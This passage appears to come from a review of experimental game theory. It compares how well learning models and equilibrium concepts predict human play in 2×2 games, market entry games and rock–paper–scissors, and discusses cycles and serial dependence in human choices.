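A model with an ENO of 5 predicts a new pair about as well as the average of five pairs who have already played. The ENO can also be used to combine a model's prediction with the average of $m$ observed pairs. If their errors are unrelated, the model should get a weight of $\text{ENO}/(\text{ENO} + m)$ and the average the rest. After nine pairs, a model with an ENO of 13.6 would get 60% of the weight, and one with an ENO of 0.79 would get 8%.

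Pairs differed a lot. Over all 500 rounds, $S^2$ was 0.0255, so a typical player was about 16 percentage points from the average for that role in that game. Some of this variation may come from pairs getting stuck. In one of the 30 estimation games, which has a similar structure to the running example, the row player chose the equivalent of D in each of the last 300 rounds, while the column player chose the equivalent of L 95% of the time. Against L, switching to U would have raised the row player's chance of winning from 78% to 96%.

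### Results on the ten test games

Most of the learning models in the test use the logit rule and update attractions as weighted averages:

$$A_k(t+1) = (1-w)A_k(t) + w\,v_k(t).$$

In the reinforcement version, players update only the action they chose, and $v_k$ is 100 after a win and 0 after a loss. In stochastic fictitious play, they update both actions, and $v_k$ is the chance of winning with action $k$ against the opponent's actual choice. Each rule has a normalized version, which divides $\lambda$ by a running measure of how far payoffs fall short of the best recent payoff, so players respond less sharply when payoffs vary a lot. None of these is the cumulative rule in which learning slows over time, although Erev and colleagues report that the older reinforcement rules and payoff assessment performed similarly.

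The last three columns of the table show the typical miss, $\sqrt{M - S^2}$, in percentage points. Subtracting $S^2$ removes the variation between pairs.

| Model | Error, 30 games | Error, 10 games | ENO | Miss, all rounds | Miss, first 100 | Miss, last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 0.0223 | 0.0274 | 13.6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Normalized reinforcement | 0.0215 | 0.0273 | 14.0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
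| Stochastic fictitious play | 0.0239 | 0.0287 | 8.9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Normalized fictitious play | 0.0270 | 0.0274 | 13.6 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| EWA | 0.0211 | 0.0284 | 8.7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Impulse balance | 0.0333 | 0.0293 | 6.8 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.0389 | 0.0572 | 0.79 | 18 | 21 | 17 |

(The published error for stochastic fictitious play implies an ENO of 8.0 rather than the published 8.9.)

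The play of a single pair therefore predicts the next pair's play better than the equilibrium does. The two reinforcement rules and normalized fictitious play predict it better than the play of the nine pairs in each test game could. To estimate how often people choose each action in a new game of this kind, simulating one of these models would be better than running a small experiment.

EWA fitted the 30 estimation games best but predicted the test games less well than three simpler models. It has five parameters, while the other learning models have two, so it probably overfitted the estimation data. Normalized fictitious play fitted the estimation games worst of all the learning models but tied for second place on the test games. It even had an ENO of 9.9 with parameters that Eyal Ert and Ido Erev had estimated in a different setting, where individuals chose between several options without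 an opponent. That result is better evidence that the model generalizes than its fit to any one set of games.

The models' ranking changes as players gain experience. Over the first 100 rounds, both reinforcement rules had an ENO of about 37, compared with 9.8 for stochastic fictitious play, 7 for EWA and 4.7 for impulse balance. Over the last 100, normalized fictitious play reached 107, while plain reinforcement fell to 13. Impulse balance rose to 31, as one would expect of a stationary concept. The equilibrium's ENO also rose, from 0.74 to 1.36, so after 400 rounds of practice its prediction was as useful as data from slightly more than one observed pair.

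The very high ENOs deserve some caution because the ENO's denominator is close to zero when a model's error is close to $S^2$, so tiny changes in the error can change the ENO greatly. Normalized fictitious play had an error of 0.0387 over the last 100 rounds, when $S^2$ was 0.0384. An error of 0.0390 would have cut its ENO from 107 to about 59, and an error slightly below $S^2$ would have left it undefined. Misses in percentage points are less sensitive to such changes, and by that measure the best and worst learning models differ by less than four points over the last 100 rounds.

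Ten games are also a small sample. The equilibrium's error was 0.0389 on the 30 games and 0.0572 on the ten, although it has no parameters to fit and so should have had similar errors on both. If pairs varied equally in both sets, the equilibrium missed by about 12 points in the 30 games and 18 in the ten. Impulse balance, again with the original double weight on losses, had an error of 0.0338 on the 30 games and 0.0303 on the ten, so its lead over the equilibrium was about five times as large on the ten. It was more accurate on both sets, but how much more accurate it would be on another game is uncertain.

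An ENO also depends on what counts as one observation. A rough calculation from the corrected Bonn results gives the Nash equilibrium an ENO of about a quarter of a group of eight players, and the other four concepts ENOs of about two groups. This doesn't mean that the concepts predicted worse in Bonn, because a group's average varies much less than one pair's, so each observation predicts better.

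### Two learning rules built from stationary concepts

Chmura and colleagues turned impulse balance and action sampling into learning rules and compared them with reinforcement learning and self-tuning EWA on the Bonn games.

In impulse-matching learning, a player keeps an impulse sum $R_j$ for each action $j$. After every round, the action that would have paid more against the opponent's choice gains the difference:

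$$R_j(t+1) = R_j(t) + \max\big(0,\ \pi_j(t) - \pi_i(t)\big), \qquad P_j(t) = \frac{R_j(t)}{R_i(t) + R_j(t)}.$$

Here $i$ is the other action, and the payoffs are those of the transformed game, in which gains above the security level are halved. The player chooses each action with probability one half until both sums are positive. An action gains an impulse whether or not the player chose it, whereas in impulse balance equilibrium only a mistake produces an impulse.

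In the running example, each L adds 0.5 to the row player's sum for U, and each R adds 9.5 to the sum for D. After seven Ls and three Rs the sums are 3.5 and 28.5, so U has a probability of 0.11. If the column players have chosen L in a share $q$ of past rounds, the probability of U is

$$p = \frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q + 9.5(1-q)}.$$

Rearranging gives $9.5\,p(1-q) = 0.5\,(1-p)q$, which is the row player's impulse balance equation, so the rule and impulse balance have the same rest point in 2×2 games. The rule needs only the counts used in fictitious play, but its response changes gradually with $q$ instead of jumping at 10/11.

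An action-sampling learner best-responds to $n$ of the opponent's past actions, drawn at random with replacement. With $n = 12$, the row player in the running example chooses U when at least 11 of the sampled actions are L. The probability of this is $q^{12} + 12q^{11}(1-q)$, where $q$ is L's share of the column player's past actions. Setting $q$ to the observed 69.0% gives 7.4%. Impulse matching gives 10.5%, and the Bonn students chose U 7.9% of the time.

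The table shows the results of Chmura and colleagues' simulations. The last column gives the mean squared error over all twelve games, with the errors for U and L added together.

| Rule | U, running example | L, running example | Error, twelve games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse matching | 0.063 | 0.574 | about 0.0045 |
| Action sampling, $n = 12$ | 0.095 | 0.710 | 0.0047 |
| Reinforcement | 0.121 | 0.345 | about 0.08 |
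| Self-tuning EWA | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.081 |
| Observed | 0.079 | 0.690 | |

Action sampling predicted play better in the constant-sum games, while impulse matching did better in the others. The corresponding stationary concepts showed the same pattern. Loss aversion does not explain the whole advantage of impulse matching. When Chmura and colleagues gave the other rules the same transformed payoffs that impulse matching uses, reinforcement learning improved but still did much worse than impulse matching, and the predictions of the other two rules got worse.

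Reinforcement and self-tuning EWA nearly tie partly because the measure scores each simulated group separately and so penalizes a model whose groups differ from one another. Averaging the simulated groups first lowers reinforcement's error to about 0.045 but leaves self-tuning EWA's near 0.08. Reinforcement therefore predicted average proportions clearly better than self-tuning EWA, though still worse than the Nash equilibrium, whose error was 0.026.

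A working-paper version of the study, *Learning in experimental 2 x 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2008), includes simulations of impulse-balance learning, in which players receive an impulse only after a mistake. Impulse-balance learning has the same rest point as impulse matching in these games, but in the running example its simulated players chose U 16% of the time and L 42%. They probably receive too few impulses to settle within 200 rounds.

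These results do not test the models on new games, because Selten and Chmura had already used the same data to compare the stationary concepts, and the sample size of 12 is the one that fits the data best. Chmura and colleagues recommend simulating impulse matching when there are no earlier data on a game, because it has no parameter to fit. The closest thing to an independent check is how impulse balance did in the randomly drawn games, where it missed by about six points overall.

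### Why the best rule for proportions was not the best for the next choice

When the four rules had to predict each student's next choice from that student's real history, self-tuning EWA came first and impulse matching second. Reinforcement and action sampling followed. Self-tuning EWA was the best of these rules for 47% of the students, and impulse matching for 23%. For 13%, the best prediction was simply that they would repeat their last choice. Impulse matching led over the first ten rounds, before self-tuning EWA had much history to work with. (The 2008 working paper reports that repeating the last choice beat every learning rule, but the published article reverses this.)

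Self-tuning EWA gives more weight to the chosen action than to the other, so its predictions for a row player who always chooses D can differ from those for one who sometimes tries U. Impulse matching and action sampling, like the belief models, use only the opponent's moves, so their predictions don't depend on the row player's own past choices.

Knowing a player's habits helps to predict the next choice but does not explain where the habits come from. Consider a rule by which people choose each action with probability equal to its share of their past choices, starting from one imaginary choice of each. Given real histories, the rule soon predicts that one person will choose L 90% of the time and another 50%. Simulated players start with no habits, so they drift to whatever share their first few choices happen to produce, and every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever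 the payoffs.

Self-tuning EWA responds to payoffs, but in simulations this improves its predictions only slightly. With $\lambda = 0$, simulated players choose each action with equal probability, and the error on the twelve games is 0.097. The best value of $\lambda$ reduces this only to 0.081. At 0.436, the value that best predicts the next choice, the error is about 0.10, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.39. A higher $\lambda$ probably amplifies the feedback loop that Chmura and colleagues suspect, in which simulated players learn from each other's inaccurate choices.

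Action sampling, by contrast, produced simulated proportions close to those observed but predicted next choices worse than the fixed observed proportions did. Its best sample size also fell from 12 to 6. A rule that treats everyone alike can get the average right because people's differences cancel out, but those differences add error to its predictions of single choices.

### Games with more than two players

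*A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* (Erev, Ert and Roth, 2010) extended the random-games approach to four players. In each round, every player either enters a market or stays out. Each entrant earns $10 - kE + G$, where $E$ is the number of entrants and $G$ is a gamble that pays either a high or a low amount and averages about zero. Staying out pays a smaller gamble that averages zero. Players did not know this payoff rule, but after each round they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid.

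If each of the other three players enters with probability $p$, an entrant expects $1 + 3p$ entrants in total. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, entering must pay zero on average, so

$$10 - k(1 + 3p) = 0.$$

With $k = 4$, this gives $p = 0.5$ whatever the gamble, but actual entry rates varied with the gamble. In one game with $k = 4$, the gamble usually paid 20 but lost 80 a fifth of the time, and people entered in 63% of the last 25 rounds. In another, the gamble usually lost 4 but paid 60 in 6% of rounds, and people entered in 41% of the last 25. Players seem to have given too little weight to the rare outcome in both games, as one would expect if they relied on a few past rounds.

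The organizers ran 40 random games for 50 rounds each, published the results and invited other researchers to predict play in 40 new games. They scored predictions of entry rates, average earnings and how often players switched, on a scale where a perfect model would score about 1. The scores below, from a correction that Erev, Ert and Roth published in 2010, measure how well the models fit the first 40 games, not how well they predicted the new ones.

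| Model | Overall score | Typical miss in entry rate, last 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 24.3 | 19 points |
| Reinforcement | 11.7 | 15 points |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 7.7 | 8 points |
| EWA | 6.6 | 11 points |
| Normalized fictitious play | 4.2 | 7 points |
| I-SAW | 1.4 | 2 points |

The equilibrium's typical error is about as large as in the 2×2 test games, but the learning models rank differently. Reinforcement predicted the first 100 rounds of those games best, but here it fits worst of the learning models after a similar amount of play. One likely reason is that the gamble makes a player's own payoffs noisy, so information about the other action is more valuable.

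In I-SAW, short for "inertia, sampling and weighting", a player chooses in one of three ways. Sometimes the player explores by entering with a fixed probability. Sometimes the player repeats the last choice, which is more likely when recent payoffs were unsurprising. Otherwise the player compares the two actions by combining each one's average payoff over all past rounds with its average in a random sample of one to three rounds. The details differ from player to player. Erev, Ert and Roth designed the model around eight patterns they had seen in the data, including a 75% repetition rate, so its good fit to those data is to be expected.

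I-SAW's predictions for the 40 new games are more impressive. It scored 1.17 on them, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2011) report in *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games*. Their own model, which won the competition with a score of 1.02, changes I-SAW only by limiting players' sampling to the last six rounds. The evidence for this limit is weaker than the win suggests. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two sets of games, estimating on the second and predicting the first, the best limit was eight rounds and the advantage almost vanished, with their model scoring 1.61 and I-SAW 1.62. I-SAW had already achieved most of the improvement over the standard learning models, and *Market Entry Prediction Competition 2010* describes three other entries built on it.

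The competition shows that models based on small samples and inertia can predict play in new four-player games, but each player had only two actions. Unlike in the 2×2 experiments, players also did not know the payoff rule, and chance events strongly affected their earnings. In the 3×3 experiments, which had more actions, generalized impulse balance predicted play better than the Nash equilibrium, but this result does not establish how the learning rules would rank. Four percentage points is therefore a reasonable error to expect from a good learning model in a new constant-sum 2×2 game, but there is little reason to assume the same accuracy in games with more actions.

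## Cycles and serial dependence in human play

In the equilibrium of a completely mixed game, players choose each action in the right proportions and independently of earlier rounds, so that the opponent cannot predict their choices. Someone who strictly alternates between two actions matches the proportions of a half-and-half equilibrium, but anyone could predict the next move.

The usual test of independence counts runs, which are unbroken streaks of one action. In 200 rounds with equal numbers of two actions, a random order has about 101 runs. Strict alternation has 200, so the test detects it easily. But in the four-step best-response cycle, the row player chooses U, U, D, D and so on, which gives 100 runs, so the test can't distinguish it from random play. To detect this cycle, researchers also have to check whether choices depend on the opponent's earlier moves.

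### O'Neill's game

In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, each player picks an Ace, a Two, a Three or a Joker. The first player wins if both pick the Joker or if they pick two different number cards, and the second player wins otherwise. If the second player chooses the Joker with probability $j$ and the three number cards equally often, the first player wins with probability $j$ by choosing the Joker and $\tfrac23(1-j)$ by choosing any number card. These probabilities are equal when $j = 0.4$, and the same calculation for the second player gives the same value. In equilibrium, both players choose the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of rounds.

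Overall play came very close to this. Twenty-five fixed pairs played 105 rounds for five cents a win. First players chose the Joker 36.2% of the time and second players 42.6%, and first players won 41.0% of rounds.

Individual players were much further from equilibrium, as the figures for each player in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) show. They chose the Joker between 16% and 72% of the time. For 14 of the 50 players, the rate was more than two standard deviations from the equilibrium rate of 40%, whereas chance would produce two or three such players. In one pair, the second player chose the Joker in 76 of the 105 rounds. The first player would have won 72% of those rounds by always choosing the Joker, but chose it only a third of the time and won 42%.

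Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, found strong serial correlation in the players' choices and no sign that play moved towards equilibrium as players gained experience. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)*, a set of lecture slides, summarizes their tests of what each player's use of the Joker depended on. The player's own last two choices mattered for 48% of players, and the opponent's last two for 30%. Allowing for every kind of dependence, the figure was 62%. The opponent's choice in the same round mattered for only 8%, close to the 5% expected by chance at the usual significance level. Players' choices were therefore partly predictable, but their opponents seem not to have predicted them.

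O'Neill (1991), in *Comments on Brown and Rosenthal's Reexamination*, defended the equilibrium as an approximation. The two sides were largely judging different predictions. The equilibrium's forecast of the overall proportions missed the use of the Joker by less than four percentage points, but it leaves out information in a player's earlier choices that helps predict the next one.

In a later experiment, Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, had 18 pairs of individuals and 18 pairs of two-person teams play O'Neill's game, and analysed 132 rounds. Every combination of choices had a frequency within about two percentage points of equilibrium, and for individuals, a test on these frequencies did not reject the equilibrium (p = 0.38). Yet both individuals' and teams' choices were serially correlated. Teams won about equally often with each action, but individuals did not.

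### Too much switching, and sometimes too little

In O'Neill's data, Walker and Wooders rejected independence for 15 of the 50 players, and 13 of those switched between the Joker and the number cards too often. Psychologists have long known that people switch too often when they try to produce a random sequence. According to the lecture slides, Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu compared three tasks, each with 150 choices. They rejected randomness for 80% of people who tried to imitate coin tosses, 65% of those who wrote down all their moves in matching pennies in advance, and 40% of those who played the game round by round. Having an opponent seems to make people more random, though it could just interrupt their attempts to balance the sequence.

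One explanation is that people remember their last few choices and pick the next one to even out the numbers. The estimated chance of another head is 0.42 after one head, 0.32 after two and 0.21 after three. None of the standard learning rules includes this tendency. Belief learning models do not use a player's own past choices, and reinforcement learning models usually make a player more likely to repeat an action that has given high payoffs.

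Poor randomising does not explain all of the deviations from equilibrium. In *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis* (Shachat, 2002), players of O'Neill's game stated the mixtures they wanted to use, which did not require them to randomise, and these mixtures still did not match the equilibrium.

Other players switch too rarely. Shachat and colleagues paired people with an equilibrium-playing computer and estimated how often each person used one of four strategies: always Left, always Right, an even mixture or the equilibrium mixture. In the zero-sum game, their estimates imply that people would eventually spend more than 30% of the time repeating a single action and less than 17% playing the equilibrium mixture. People repeating one action tended to switch directly to repeating the other. A human opponent might have punished such streaks, but the players did not know they were facing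 a computer, so fear of exploitation cannot have restrained them much.

### Professional athletes

A tennis serve resembles a 2×2 game in which the server aims left or right and the receiver tries to guess the direction. Nobody can observe the receiver's guess or the exact payoffs, but in equilibrium a server should win equally often with both directions. Walker and Wooders tested this on 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top players, with a separate test for each server and side of the court in each match. They rejected equal win rates in 1 of 40 tests, where chance alone would produce two rejections. The same test rejected equal win rates for 10 of O'Neill's 50 players.

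The tennis result does not rule out fairly large mistakes. In Walker and Wooders's numerical example, the receiver should anticipate a serve to the left two-thirds of the time. If all receivers anticipated left only half the time, servers would win 68.5% of points when serving left and 61% when serving right. The joint test on all 40 cases would detect that difference only 58% of the time.

Tennis players also switched direction too often. The test rejected independence in 5 of the 40 cases, and the p-value for all cases together was 0.001. *Nash at Wimbledon*, which uses about half a million serves, also finds that win rates are close to the theory's prediction, particularly for men, but that the directions of successive serves are not independent.

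Soccer players come closer to the mixed-strategy prediction. Okano describes a 2003 study by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta in which penalty kickers scored equally often in each direction and their choices were serially independent. According to the lecture slides, this independence is unsurprising because penalties are rare and different players often take them. A player who takes a penalty every few weeks has little reason to choose a direction based on the previous kick.

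In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional soccer players play a 2×2 game in the laboratory with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to equilibrium and their choices were serially independent, while college students were far from equilibrium. But in later experiments by Steven Levitt and colleagues, professionals did no better than students, so it is doubtful that skill at mixing on the field transfers to matrix games. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt argue that many field studies were too small to detect departures from equilibrium. They conclude from larger data sets on baseball and American football that professionals do not play minimax.

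The field evidence for equal win rates is much stronger than the evidence for independent choices. Even in tennis, where players have a strong incentive to be unpredictable, the last serve helps predict the next one.

### Shapley's example

Learning can also produce serial dependence. In Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example of fictitious play, neither the players' actions nor the long-run proportions of those actions converge. In a simple version, each player has three actions. The row player earns 1 by matching the column player's action, and the column player earns 1 by playing 2 against 1, 3 against 2 or 1 against 3. All other payoffs are zero.

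If both start with action 1, the row player has no reason to switch, but the column player moves to 2. Once the column player has chosen 2 often enough, the row player follows. The column player then moves to 3, and play continues this way through six cells. Each stage has to outweigh a longer history, so in the long run it lasts about 1.47 times as long as the previous stage, and each full circuit takes about ten times as long as the last. Each action's share of past play keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at its equilibrium share of one-third.

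If players discount older rounds, they still circle, but each circuit now takes about the same time, so the proportions averaged over many circuits settle down. Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins call this average the TASP, short for "time average of the Shapley polygon", after the shape that beliefs trace out. In the example above, the TASP is one-third for each action, the same as the Nash equilibrium, so average play would look like equilibrium even though the players never stopped circling.

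### A game in which the cycle has a different average

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) used rock–paper–scissors with a fourth action, "Dumb", to separate the two predictions. The table gives a player's own payoff in the paper's unstable game.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| **Paper** | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
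| **Dumb** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

In the stable game, a tie between two identical actions other than Dumb pays 60 and a win pays 150. Everything else is the same.

Suppose opponents choose Dumb with probability $d$ and the other three actions equally often. In both games, Rock, Paper and Scissors each have an average payoff of $70(1-d) + 20d$, and Dumb has an average payoff of $90(1-d)$. Dumb does better than the others when $d$ is below 1/2 and worse when it is above. The only equilibrium gives Dumb a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

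In the unstable game, a win earns 30 more than a tie and a loss earns 90 less, so the theory predicts that any imbalance among Rock, Paper and Scissors will lead to growing swings between them. Once the swings are large enough for the best of the three to earn 90 against opponents who avoid Dumb, Dumb is no longer the best response, whatever share of opponents play it, and players abandon it. The TASP is one-third each for Rock, Paper and Scissors and zero for Dumb. In the stable game, a win earns 90 more than a tie and a loss earns 60 less, so the swings die out and play should approach the equilibrium.

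If players choose noisily, following the logit rule, the unstable game produces cycles only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.17. Raising payoffs has the same effect as raising $\lambda$, so above this threshold higher payoffs should make Dumb rarer in the unstable game. Quantal response equilibrium predicts that higher payoffs make Dumb more common in both games, because a higher $\lambda$ brings it closer to the Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium does not change with the scale of the payoffs.

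Cason and colleagues ran three sessions of each game at $2 per 100 points and three at $5. In each session, 12 students played random opponents for 80 rounds, though a tornado warning ended one session after 70. After every round, the students saw how often the 12 players had chosen each action.

| Action | Nash, both games | TASP, unstable game | Unstable game, low payoffs | Unstable game, high payoffs | Stable game, low payoffs | Stable game, high payoffs |
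|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumb | 50% | 0% | 37% | 26% | 42% | 38% |
| Rock | 17% | 33% | 22% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Paper | 17% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Scissors | 17% | 33% | 21% | 28% | 20% | 21% |

Players chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high payoffs, which the TASP predicts but the two equilibrium concepts do not. The evidence for an effect of payoffs in that game is modest, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.05 from six sessions. In the stable game, Dumb was slightly less common with higher payoffs when it should have been more common, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

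The TASP predicted the actual weights badly. Dumb's share was far from zero and rose over time in all four conditions. Cason and colleagues estimate that it would eventually settle at about 22% in the unstable game with high payoffs. The observed 26% is also very close to the 25% that random choice would produce, although there is no obvious reason why higher stakes would make people choose more randomly.

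The players' stated beliefs also give some support for continued cycling. In the unstable game with high payoffs, beliefs changed only 2% less from round to round in the second half of the session than in the first, compared with 20% to 27% less in the other three conditions.

Experience-weighted attraction, the learning model that Cason and colleagues fitted, does not explain these results. Their estimates of $\lambda$ were far below 0.17 and did not rise systematically with payoffs. The estimated weight on foregone payoffs was close to zero, even when they allowed the other parameters to differ between players. According to the theory, players with such a low $\lambda$ should not have cycled, and payoffs should have had the opposite effect on Dumb. So the theory predicted which condition would differ from the others, but the mechanism behind the difference remains unclear.

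### Cycles around the right average

*A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs played one of two 3×3 games, each with a single, mixed equilibrium. Learning theory predicted that the equilibrium would be stable in one game and unstable in the other if payoffs were high enough. The data showed strong cycles, but average play was close to equilibrium in both games, with high and low payoffs alike. Cason and colleagues cite several experiments on price competition in which sellers' prices similarly had roughly the equilibrium distribution overall but kept moving in cycles.

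Populations playing rock–paper–scissors also circle, and such cycles turn up in a wide range of games. A simple measure compares the shares of two actions in successive rounds. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are their distances from their own averages, the mean of

$$x_t\,y_{t+1} - y_t\,x_{t+1}$$

is close to zero for independent play and moves away from zero when the shares rotate in a consistent direction. For the row player's U and the column player's L in the four-step best-response cycle, it is −0.5 in every round.

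Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, used a measure of this kind to re-examine six versions of experiments, two in discrete time and four in continuous time, in which people chose a price or location from a continuous range. They divided the range into 10 to 100 intervals, measured the rotation between every pair of intervals and compared it with the rotation predicted by the replicator dynamic near equilibrium. The prediction was statistically significant in all 60 comparisons, and the main pattern was a single wave travelling once around the range. They report that the same approach also works in older experiments, including O'Neill's game.

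The p-values overstate the strength of this evidence. They fall from around one in a million to less than $10^{-80}$ as the same choices are divided into more intervals, even though the finer division adds no new evidence. The method also provides little evidence about how people learn, since Wang and colleagues report that other dynamics predict much the same pattern of rotation.

### Direction, speed and size

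The direction of a cycle does little to identify the learning rule. In the running example, best response, stochastic fictitious play and reinforcement all move play in the same direction, because all three make actions with higher payoffs more common. In one of Cason and colleagues' sessions, Paper was common early on, then Scissors became more common, and then Rock, the order expected under any of these rules.

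Speed is more informative. The calculations below are for the running example, and those for the logit rule and reinforcement are approximations for small cycles.

| Rule | Rounds per cycle |
|---|---|
| Best response to the last round | 4 |
| Strict best response to beliefs, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 29 |
| Logit response to beliefs, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1.5$ | about 41 |
| Fictitious play, all rounds weighted equally | 243 for the first, then longer |
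| Cumulative reinforcement, after 200 rounds | about 4,000 |

Cycles that appear within a session of 80 rounds therefore suggest that players give recent rounds more weight. They don't rule out reinforcement, which also speeds up if players forget. Cason and colleagues estimated that players carried over only about 90% of their past scores from one round to the next.

The rules also differ in the size of the swings. Players who respond only to the last round swing all the way from one action to the other. With the logit rule and the parameters in the table, a swing shrinks by about 9% per round and has almost vanished after one full cycle. Chance variation in people's choices keeps starting new swings, so this rule produces small, irregular cycles around a stable average. This pattern is closer to the 3×3 and pricing experiments, where play cycled but the proportions stayed near equilibrium,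 than the perfectly regular cycle of a strict best response is.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, an even simpler rule, can also produce cycles. The player repeats an action after a win and changes it after a loss. If a "win" means choosing the better action against the opponent's move, the rule is identical to myopic best response in any 2×2 game, so it fits the Bonn data just as badly.

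With three actions, the rule doesn't specify which action losers switch to. A player whose Rock lost to Paper could copy the winner by choosing Paper, or choose Scissors to beat it. In a large population where a few losers revise their choice each round, both responses make Paper more common after Rock has been common, and Scissors more common after Paper. The cycles continue if losers copy the winner and die out if they try to beat the winner's last action. Researchers therefore cannot infer how individual losers respond from the direction of a population's cycle, and need to look at each player's choices after a loss.

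Okano's data contain one such pattern. The second player loses when both players choose the Joker, so a second player who followed the rule would then switch to a number card. Among individuals, however, second players tended to choose the Joker and lose several times in a row. Teams did not show this tendency.

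## How well people detect an opponent's pattern, and what the standard models miss

Neither fictitious play nor experience-weighted attraction (EWA) tracks what the opponent does after a particular move, so a player who follows either rule can keep failing against someone whose next move is obvious.

Suppose an opponent in rock–paper–scissors repeatedly plays rock, paper and scissors in that order. A win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who strictly best-responds to discounted beliefs gives the most weight to the opponent's latest move and, once the history is long enough, always plays the move that beats it. The opponent plays that same move next, so every round from then on is a tie for any discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. If the opponent reverses the cycle, the player loses every round instead.

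Separate counts of what follows rock, paper and scissors would reveal either pattern within a few rounds. Rutström and Wilcox's second belief, which depends on the outcome of the last round, works this way. However, the number of situations to track grows quickly, from 3 for the opponent's last move to 9 for both players' last moves and 81 for both players' moves in the last two rounds.

### People against learning programs

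People exploit opponents who follow a rigid rule. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2002) reviews several early experiments. In David Messick's 1967 study, people who played against a program using strict fictitious play earned substantially more than the value of the game, and even more when the program based its choices on only the last five rounds.

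In the running example, a short memory can hurt the row player. A column player who times each R correctly earns about 9.8 points per round against strict fictitious play with unlimited memory. A row player who remembers only five rounds tries U after five Ls in a row. The column player can then earn 9 points five times and 18 once, an average of 10.5 per round.

People also partly adjust to an opponent who mixes actions in fixed, non-equilibrium proportions. In John Fox's 1972 experiment, a computer chose one action 60% of the time for 200 rounds. People chose the best response slightly more than half the time at first and about 75% of the time later. They were moving away from their own equilibrium strategy, which gave the best response a probability of 0.21, so they must have been responding to the computer's play.

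Reinforcement learning and EWA are harder to exploit because they choose at random, with probabilities that usually change slowly. Shachat and Swarthout estimated both models from the play of human pairs, then recruited new pairs, who played each other for 23 rounds. From round 24 on, each person unknowingly played against a program running one of the two models, which had been updating its scores since round 1.

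Shachat and Swarthout used two games. One was the zero-sum game in which both players choose Left two-thirds of the time in equilibrium. In the other, each player could take a safe point or gamble on 2 points or nothing, and the equilibrium was to choose each option half the time. They used only the reinforcement program in this second game because of problems estimating EWA.

People mostly played against the programs as they would have against another person. How often they chose Left differed clearly only among row players in the zero-sum game. Neither side exploited the other. In six comparisons, a program never earned significantly more against a person than another person did, and in two of them it earned significantly less.

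The small gains from deviating near an equilibrium help explain this. In the gambling game, if the opponent chooses the player's winning side 60% of the time instead of 50%, gambling earns the player an average of 1.2 points instead of 1. But a player who only counted the opponent's moves would need about 100 rounds before the difference between 60% and 50% reached two standard errors.

The programs still behaved differently from people. When a person chose Left more or less often than in equilibrium, the program usually shifted towards its best response by a predictable but modest amount. Against one person who took the safe point every time, the program chose its best response only about 70% of the time. Pairs of people showed no such relationship between one player's share of Left and the other's. In an earlier draft, Shachat and Swarthout concluded that people are more likely to choose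 the best response once they have detected something to exploit, rather than adjusting smoothly.

### Fifteen programmed opponents

Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul used programmed opponents to test which patterns people can detect. In their 2024 experiment, 411 people each played 300 rounds of rock–paper–scissors with the payoffs given above. Brockbank and Vul told players that the opponent's strategy was fixed, but not what it was.

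Seven of the fifteen opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. The other eight kept counts of the player's past moves, predicted the next one and always played the move that would beat it. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people won against the fixed rules. The middle column of the table gives the number of combinations of past moves a player would have to tell apart to predict the opponent.

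| What the opponent's next move depends on | Combinations | Players' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One player's last move (four opponents) | 3 | 57.9% to 66.5% |
| Its own last move and whether it won, tied or lost (two opponents) | 9 | 41.3% and 39.7% |
| Its own last two moves and the last result (one opponent) | 27 | 34.1% |

Random play wins a third of rounds, and someone who knew the rule could win about 90% of them. Against the four simple opponents, people therefore won as often as if they had known the rule in roughly half the rounds and guessed in the rest. Against the most complex opponent, they did no better than chance.

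People did surprisingly poorly against the middle group. One of these two opponents repeated its last move after a win, switched to the move that would beat its last move after a loss, and switched to the move that would lose to its last move after a tie. A player who learned only one of these three cases and guessed in the other two would still win at least 48% of rounds, assuming the opponent's departures from its rule were evenly split between the other moves. A player who knew only what the opponent did after losing would win about 77%, because after each win the player could predict the opponent's next move. An average of about 40% therefore suggests that many people didn't learn even one case for most of the game.

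Lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. In 300 rounds, each of the 9 combinations would come up about 33 times on average, and each of the 27 about 11 times. That is enough for a patient player with pencil and paper to learn rules that hold 90% of the time.

Players did worse against the adaptive opponents. They won less than a third of rounds against the two hardest, so the programs were finding patterns in the players' choices. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used the data from all fifteen opponents to look for a better model of how people choose.

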